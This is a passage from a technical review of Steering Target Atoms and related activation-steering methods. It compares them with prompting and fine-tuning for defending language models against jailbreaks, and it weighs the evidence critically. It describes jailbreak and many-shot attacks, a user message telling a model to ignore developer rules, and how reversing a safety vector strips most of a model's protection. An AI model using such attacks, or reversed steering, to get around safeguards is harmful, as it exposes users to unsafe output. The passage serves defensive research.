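The same group later studied this trade-off directly. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate a model's *preference* for a behavior from its *utility*, meaning its ability to write a sensible answer at all. They take a question *q* with one answer that shows the behavior, $A_p$, and one that shows the opposite, $A_n$, and look at the probability the model gives to each:

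$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P(A_p \mid q)}{P(A_n \mid q)}$$

Utility depends on *S*, the sum of the two probabilities:

$$\text{utility} = \log\frac{S}{1 - S}$$

Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 3% and 1%, and steering changes them to 0.9% and 0.1%. The first answer is now nine times as likely as the second, up from three times, so preference rises from 1.10 to 2.20. But the combined probability of the two sensible answers has fallen from 4% to 1%, so utility drops from −3.18 to −4.60. Utility is an imperfect measure, because it would also drop if the model switched to a different but equally good answer.

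In the experiments, preference rose linearly with the multiplier at first, then leveled off. Utility peaked near a multiplier of zero and declined in both directions. Scaling the weight changes from fine-tuning up and down produced the same pattern, so the trade-off isn't specific to steering vectors. The researchers propose that a large push moves the hidden state out of the region the later layers learned to handle. Curves based on this idea fit the data very well, but they have eight or nine adjustable parameters, so the fit is only weak support for this explanation.

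The paper doesn't test STA, though it uses the tuned Gemma at layer 20, the same layer as the STA experiments. It also leaves safety-critical content largely unexplored. Its most relevant result for STA may be that a plain difference vector, essentially CAA, compares poorly with trained vectors. On a 0–4 scale for power-seeking answers, the unsteered model scored 1.87, the difference vector 2.95 and the best trained vector 3.62. If the same holds for safety, a lead over CAA is little evidence of how STA would compare with the best current steering vectors.

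### How much data STA needs

Steering with only four examples raised the base model's defense success rate from 62.30% to 74.60% on SafeEdit and from 57.63% to 76.40% on RealToxicityPrompts. Wang and colleagues attribute these figures to the tuned model, but the starting values are those of the base model. Four examples gave nearly all of the improvement reported in the main results on RealToxicityPrompts, where STA scores 76.98%, but less than half of it on SafeEdit.

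Performance improved up to about 128 examples and then stayed flat. On SafeEdit, STA was slightly worse than CAA with fewer than 32 examples and clearly better with more. It was better than CAA at every sample size on RealToxicityPrompts. The weakness on small samples fits Wang and colleagues' remark that the frequency threshold needs plenty of data. With very little data, CAA is at least as good a choice against jailbreaks, and it is simpler.

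### Fine-tuning and a single refusal feature

Wang and colleagues also compared STA with two ways of retraining the model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

| Method | Base: safety | Base: GSM8K | Tuned: safety | Tuned: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
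| Unsteered | 59.97 | 67.55 | 83.89 | 75.66 |
| SFT | 63.45 | 69.07 | 94.62 | 76.50 |
| DPO | 69.76 | 69.83 | 98.47 | 75.36 |
| STA | 83.45 | 65.05 | 97.56 | 71.65 |

STA made the base model much safer than DPO did, and it improved the scores on both SafeEdit and RealToxicityPrompts. DPO raised the SafeEdit score to 81.48% but left the RealToxicityPrompts score almost unchanged at 58.05%, so it seems to have trained the model to resist jailbreaks without making its ordinary text less toxic.

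On the tuned model, DPO is slightly safer than STA and loses only 0.3 points on GSM8K, where STA loses 4. These results give little reason to choose STA for a model that already follows instructions if retraining is possible. STA and CAA both beat SFT on this model, contrary to the paper's statement that steering falls short of both SFT and DPO. STA's practical advantages are that it needs no training once an SAE exists and that users can adjust its strength or switch it off. Wang and colleagues point out that steering can also be applied on top of fine-tuning, which sounds promising, but they report no run that combines STA with their SFT or DPO models.

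A much simpler SAE method did not improve safety. O'Brien and colleagues had amplified a single refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Wang and colleagues looked for a similar feature in Gemma and steered with it. The average safety scores were 58.51 on the base model and 83.26 on the tuned one, both slightly below the scores without steering.

They left this method out of their main comparison because, in the original work, it was often effective only when the model refused every request. That doesn't explain their own result, in which the models became no safer at all. The method is very sensitive to its settings, so they may have amplified the feature too weakly or picked the wrong one, which makes the result poor evidence that steering many atoms works better than steering one.

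### Other behaviors and other data

STA's lead over CAA disappeared when Wang and colleagues tested a behavior unrelated to safety. They steered the model toward the immediate reward on myopic reward questions, which offer a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. CAA, SAE_AXBENCH and STA each raised the score from 48 to 74. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that STA has limited effectiveness on personality traits and say they don't know why.

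Side effects were small in this test. STA scored 75.66 on GSM8K, the same as the unsteered model, and CAA scored 76.95. STA used a much stricter threshold here than in the safety tests, so keeping fewer atoms may have preserved the model's math ability. But the behavior being steered was also different, and the experiment doesn't show which difference explains the result.

Changing the training data can also remove STA's advantage over CAA. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EasyEdit2*, describe a steering toolkit from the same group that includes both methods. For safety, they built the vectors from 2,000 modified examples from Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, and tested them on 1,200 RealToxicityPrompts. They steered Gemma-2-9B at layer 24, as in the STA paper's base-model experiments. The unsteered model scored 58.29, CAA 64.72 and STA 63.55. The gap between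 the two methods is only about 14 prompts, so this looks like a tie. On sentiment, with training data from movie reviews, they were even closer, at 72.76 for CAA and 72.78 for STA.

The gains were much larger in the STA paper, where CAA and STA improved the base model on RealToxicityPrompts by 16 and 19 points, than in *EasyEdit2*, where they improved it by 6 and 5. The two papers may also differ in their settings and in how they score toxicity, but the choice of examples probably matters more than the choice between CAA and STA. In the toolkit's tests, Xu and colleagues could run CAA but not STA on Qwen-2.5-7B.

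The independent tests by Liu and colleagues are more favorable. Their version of STA scored higher than CAA in five of six comparisons:

| Task | Llama-2-7B: CAA | Llama-2-7B: STA | Gemma-2-2B: CAA | Gemma-2-2B: STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxic output | 67.94 | 72.27 | 70.78 | 73.66 |
| Changing sentiment | 44.95 | 45.11 | 42.48 | 49.97 |
| Resolving knowledge conflicts | 63.61 | 69.97 | 60.34 | 58.91 |

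In a knowledge conflict, the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training, and steering is meant to control which of the two the model relies on. STA ties with CAA on sentiment with Llama, and its one loss, on Gemma, is about the size of the variation between runs. The results in the table are good reason to think that STA's advantage over CAA extends beyond the original models and sometimes beyond safety.

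But two other ways of selecting atoms scored higher than STA on Llama's sentiment task. STA scored 45.11, while choosing atoms by amplitude alone scored 59.67. A fourth selection rule, which measures how much information an atom's activation carries about the model's behavior, scored 65.63. Liu and colleagues also measured side effects only through fluency, so their results don't show whether the loss in math occurs on these models too.

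### Control at finer levels of detail

The tests so far measure broad changes, such as safer or more positive text. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that tests the same kind of behavior at three levels of detail. At the first level, the model might have to write more redundantly. At the second, it has to do this by immediately rephrasing what it has said, and at the third, by including the exact characters "(i.e.,". GPT-4.1-mini grades each answer from 0 to 4 on the requested behavior, on following the original instruction and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any grade is low, so a model can't make up for garbled text by expressing the behavior strongly.

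On the tuned Gemma, the simple difference vector's average fell from 2.76 at the first level to 0.07 at the third. A trained vector's average fell less, from 2.94 to 1.72, while prompting stayed at around 3 throughout. Increasing the steering strength generally improved the requested behavior, but past a certain point the model followed instructions less well and wrote less fluently.

SteerEval covers personality, sentiment and language features but no safety-critical topics, and it does not test STA or any other SAE method. It would be interesting to try one at the third level, because some SAE atoms respond to particular words or phrases. A method that selects individual atoms might succeed where an average over whole answers fails.

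## Steering compared with prompting

Prompting did well in SteerEval, where nobody was trying to defeat the prompt. Jailbreaks are written to do that, and Wang and colleagues claim that steering resists them better than prompting does. They first compare STA with two prompts, then compare those prompts with vectors made from them.

### Two prompts against the vectors

The first prompt is a reminder that Xie and colleagues wrote in 2023 to defend ChatGPT against jailbreaks. It tells the model to be responsible and that it "should not generate harmful or misleading content". A language model wrote the second prompt from a template based on AxBench. Wang and colleagues tried each prompt before the question, after it, and at the start of the model's answer, and reported the best position for each. The table gives the average defense success rate.

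| Model | Unsteered | Reminder | Automatic prompt | STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 59.97 | 63.24 | 60.89 | 83.45 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 83.89 | 88.58 | 87.24 | 97.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.08 | 60.50 | 61.14 | 72.23 |

On the tuned Gemma, 21.3% of the SafeEdit jailbreaks succeeded against the reminder, 24.4% against the automatic prompt, and 4.2% against STA. The rate for CAA was 8.5%, also well below both prompts, so the advantage over prompting doesn't depend on a sparse autoencoder.

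The base model is poorly suited to testing prompts because it wasn't trained to follow instructions. The reminder even lowered its RealToxicityPrompts score from 57.63% to 53.96% and its MMLU score by five points. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the rest of their comparison on the tuned model, where the prompts reduced math performance less than STA did. The automatic prompt left the GSM8K score unchanged, the reminder lowered it by 0.8 points, and STA lowered it by 4.

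Two prompts are a small sample, and the automatic one is an odd choice because it has little to do with refusing a jailbreak. It comes from a template for prompts that make a model mention a concept while answering single-choice questions, even when the concept seems out of place. That suits the myopic reward questions better, since they offer a choice, and the automatic prompt raised the score on them from 48 to 64. All three steering methods scored higher, at 74.

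The vectors were also based on more information than the prompt. Wang and colleagues built them from pairs of safe and unsafe answers, while the reminder is two sentences long. They acknowledge that they couldn't try every prompt or show that the ones they used were the best available.

### Turning a prompt into a vector

Steering Target Atoms converts the prompt into a steering vector, so that steering and prompting start from the same information. The model processes the prompt followed by a single space, then the space without the prompt. In Gemma's chat format, the space stands where the model's answer would begin. A space means almost nothing by itself, so any difference between its two hidden states should come from the prompt.

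Wang and colleagues compute the CAA version of the vector as the difference between the two hidden states. For the STA version, they select atoms from those states' SAE activations in the usual way. They then remove the prompt and add the vector while the model answers. They also tried using the prompt's mean hidden state as the vector, without subtracting anything, but this badly damaged the model's general abilities.

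The converted vectors, both CAA and STA, defended the model significantly better than the prompts they came from, so the result supports steering in general more than it supports STA. STA's selection rule also has little information to use here. With only one pair of inputs, an atom's frequency difference can only be −1, 0 or 1, and the frequency threshold mattered most in the ablation of the rule.

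This experiment addresses the objection about data well. The converted vector contains nothing from the safe and unsafe answers, so its advantage over the prompt can't come from them. The prompts may still have been weak, though. A better prompt might outperform the vectors made from these two prompts, and a vector made from that better prompt might or might not outperform it.

Steering also differs from prompting in that a developer can adjust its strength directly, by changing the vector's multiplier. With multipliers from −3 to 3, the vector made from the automatic prompt moved the SafeEdit defense rate from 61.4% to 100%. Some of the vector's advantage may therefore come from applying the instruction more strongly rather than more reliably. To check, one could scale the vector until it matched its prompt on plain harmful requests, then add the jailbreaks and see which failed first.

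### Attention to the harmful question

Wang and colleagues suggest that steering works better because it keeps the model's attention on the harmful question. When a model processes a token, attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token. The researchers measured the weight on the harmful question inside each jailbreak and found it higher with steering than with prompting. They add that a prompt's influence may fade through the layers, whereas a steering vector acts directly at the chosen layer.

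Independent evidence also connects attention to jailbreaks. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) found that attention to the harmful request falls as an attack becomes more successful, in the tuned Gemma and other models. They also built a defense that concentrates attention on fewer tokens, which reduced successful attacks. They say this may be because the model focuses on the harmful request and refuses it, or because it focuses on the surrounding text and misses the harmful part. Only the first reason would support the explanation for steering.

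The comparison between prompting and steering has its own problem because a prompt adds tokens, which take a share of the attention. If a harmful question makes up 20 of 40 tokens and the model attends to all of them equally, the question gets 50% of the attention. Adding a 30-token reminder lowers that to 29%, even if the reminder makes the model safer. A steering vector adds no tokens, so it would score better on this measure whether or not attention contributed to its success.

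Comparing the two methods layer by layer could help test whether attention explains the defense. A vector added at layer 20 can't change how earlier layers process the question, so any difference between the methods in those layers must come from the prompt's extra tokens. A stronger test would steer the model while holding its attention fixed at the unsteered values. If the defense still worked, changes in attention would not be the cause. Wang and colleagues report only that attention and safety rise together, so the attention explanation is plausible but unproven.

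### How far each method can push the model

Wang and colleagues also compared the range of behavior each method can produce. For prompting, they put up to 16 example answers, either safe or unsafe, before the question. For steering, they varied the multiplier λ from −10 to 10. The unsteered model defended against 70.37% of the SafeEdit jailbreaks.

| Method | Lowest defense rate | Highest defense rate |
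|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 examples in the prompt | 58.80% | 83.40% |
| Multiplier from −10 to 10 | 16.60% | 100% |

The 83.40% result is a useful comparison because the examples gave prompting some of the same kind of information that the vectors had. Still, the best set of examples did worse than STA, which reached 95.78% at its default multiplier of 1. Adding more safe examples didn't always make the model safer.

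The 100% defense success rate is misleading because the metric counts incoherent output as safe. When λ rose above 5, the rate reached 100%, but fluency dropped sharply because the model was no longer writing proper answers. The rate also jumped back to 100% when λ fell below −8, where the vector should have made the model as unsafe as possible. The model had begun repeating harmless tokens, and fluency had fallen from 5.39 to below 3. At −8, each of the five most likely next tokens had a probability below 8%, so the model was close to choosing words at random.

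Wang and colleagues recommend keeping λ between 0 and 6, which seems inconsistent with their report that fluency collapses above 5. Even 5 may be too high, because they based the recommendation on fluency, which can hold steady after other abilities have started to decline. At λ = 1, the tuned model was as fluent as before but had lost 4 points on GSM8K.

The range for prompting is probably too narrow, since 16 examples is not many. Earlier work on many-shot jailbreaking found that models behave worse as the number of bad examples grows to 128 or 256. Wang and colleagues mention this but say they lacked the input length and computing power to test it.

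It's also debatable whether a wide range is an advantage. At its lowest point, steering let 83.4% of the jailbreaks through, so a vector that protects a model can also remove most of its protection if someone reverses the sign. Vectors made for other purposes can weaken a model's protection by accident. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for various behaviors and found that they consistently changed how often attacks succeeded. The change was usually below 15% for plain harmful requests, but with template-based jailbreaks, some vectors raised the success rate by more than 30%. A developer who steers a model's personality would therefore need to test its safety again.

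### The length of reasoning

Steering can also control how long a model reasons. Wang and colleagues wrote one short and one long answer to "1 + 1 =" and used CAA to turn the difference into a vector. They applied it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 20 GSM8K questions, with five runs each. Positive multipliers shortened the reasoning and negative ones lengthened it. In their example, the unsteered model used about 300 tokens solving a simple question repeatedly, and steering could shorten or extend this while the answer stayed correct.

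This small experiment tested CAA, not STA. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated runs very similar, so the 100 answers at each setting amount to little more than 20 independent ones. At a multiplier of −2, the model kept repeating its solution until it hit the 3,000-token limit, so the extra length was not useful reasoning. The two answers to "1 + 1 =" also differ in tone, since the short one reads like an encyclopedia and the long one like someone thinking aloud. The researchers did not compare steering with asking the model to be brief, so the result is not evidence against prompting.

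### Prompts win when nobody attacks them

Most other comparisons favor prompting. In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested steering methods on 500 concepts for each of four model layers. The model receives an ordinary instruction and has to work the concept into its answer. As in SteerEval, the overall score is the harmonic mean of three grades from a language model, here from 0 to 2, for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*):

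$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. Two outputs from *Steering LLMs?*, which uses the same scoring, illustrate this. With a feature for alcohol turned up, the model correctly explained how to say "good evening" in French, then added a reminder to drink responsibly. This output got full marks for the concept and the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. With a feature for China turned up, the model scored zero because it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending sights in Beijing.

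Averaged over all settings, prompting scored 0.894 on AxBench. The best steering vector, which Wu and colleagues trained for the purpose, scored 0.543. A difference vector like CAA scored 0.239, and steering with a single SAE feature scored 0.165. The low SAE score is partly due to bad labels, because the benchmark relied on automatic descriptions of the features, which often described particular words and missed broader ideas.

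*Steering LLMs?* shows how much the labels matter. The study matched SAE features to the tags that users had put on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature that was active on many tokens in baseball posts, and few elsewhere, got the label "baseball". On several of the sites, steering with these features came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. It still trailed prompting, whose scores also rose with the simpler labels. The test was fairly favorable to SAEs, because it used only the best-matched features from each site and took the test concepts from those features' labels. The same approach did not steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with Llama Scope's SAEs, which may be related to STA's weak results on Llama.

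*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces SteerScope, the broadest comparison so far. It covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the tuned 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. It measures how well steering works and tracks eleven possible side effects, such as worse math performance, more social bias, weaker resistance to jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests. No activation steering method made the model express the target concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more damage on average. The strongest one on the 9B model raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but its side effects averaged 12% of each measure's full range. Methods that need no training, the group STA belongs to, generally did worse than trained ones.

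SteerScope also tests robustness to a change of language, which Wang and colleagues didn't consider. Yang and colleagues switched the instructions from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2B model, prompting kept all of its improvement in the overall score, while the difference vector kept only 46%. The vector still put the concept into the answers about as well as before, but the answers became much less fluent and less relevant to the question.

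None of this tests STA directly, because SteerScope's two SAE methods each steer with a single feature, as AxBench's do, whereas STA adds up many atoms. The task also favors prompts, because instruction-tuned models learn to follow requests like mentioning baseball, and nothing else in the input conflicts with this one.

The gap between prompting and steering also depends on how specific the request is. Xu and colleagues found that prompting the tuned Gemma averaged about 3.1 out of 4 across SteerEval, compared with 1.98 for the difference vector and 2.56 for a trained vector. Most of that gap comes from requests for exact words. For broad changes in language, such as writing more redundantly, the difference vector scored 2.98 and the better of two prompting methods scored 2.72. "Answer safely" is also a broad request, so the averages may understate how well steering works for STA's purpose.

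### Steering holds up better under attack

The closest outside test of the robustness claim is in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* by Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), from the group behind AxBench. They trained steering vectors on pairs of answers with and without a concept, then used them in reverse to suppress the concept. Without an attack, prompting was again better. On Gemma-3-27B, a prompt to avoid the concept scored 1.258 out of 2, and the vector scored 1.031.

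In the next test, the developer forbids something specific, such as giving a telephone number, and the user's message tells the model to ignore the developer's instructions. The test used 20 such rules and produced the following scores, again out of 2.

| Model | Prompt before the user's message | Prompt after it | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.561 | 0.320 | 0.952 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
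| Gemma-3-27B | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

The vector clearly outperforms the prompts on all three models. Prompts did worse as the models got larger, probably because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following the attacker's. A vector has no wording for the attacker to contradict, but it can still fail at the wrong layer. On Gemma-2-9B, the vector in the table acts at layer 20, and one at layer 31 scored 0.518, slightly below the better prompt.

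Steering's advantage over prompting was smaller against many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the input with examples of the forbidden behavior. On Gemma-3-12B, the steering vector did much better than a prompt placed before the examples but only about as well as one placed after them. But placing the prompt after the examples tends to make the model reveal the developer's instructions to the user.

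These results fit Wang and colleagues' claim well and explain why AxBench and the STA paper seem to disagree. Prompts work better when the rest of the input is neutral, and vectors often work better when it is hostile. But the vectors in this test were trained, the rules were mostly arbitrary rules about content and format, and the attacks targeted a developer's instruction rather than a model's safety training. The results make it more believable that steering resists jailbreaks better than prompting does, but they don't show that selecting atoms adds to that resistance.
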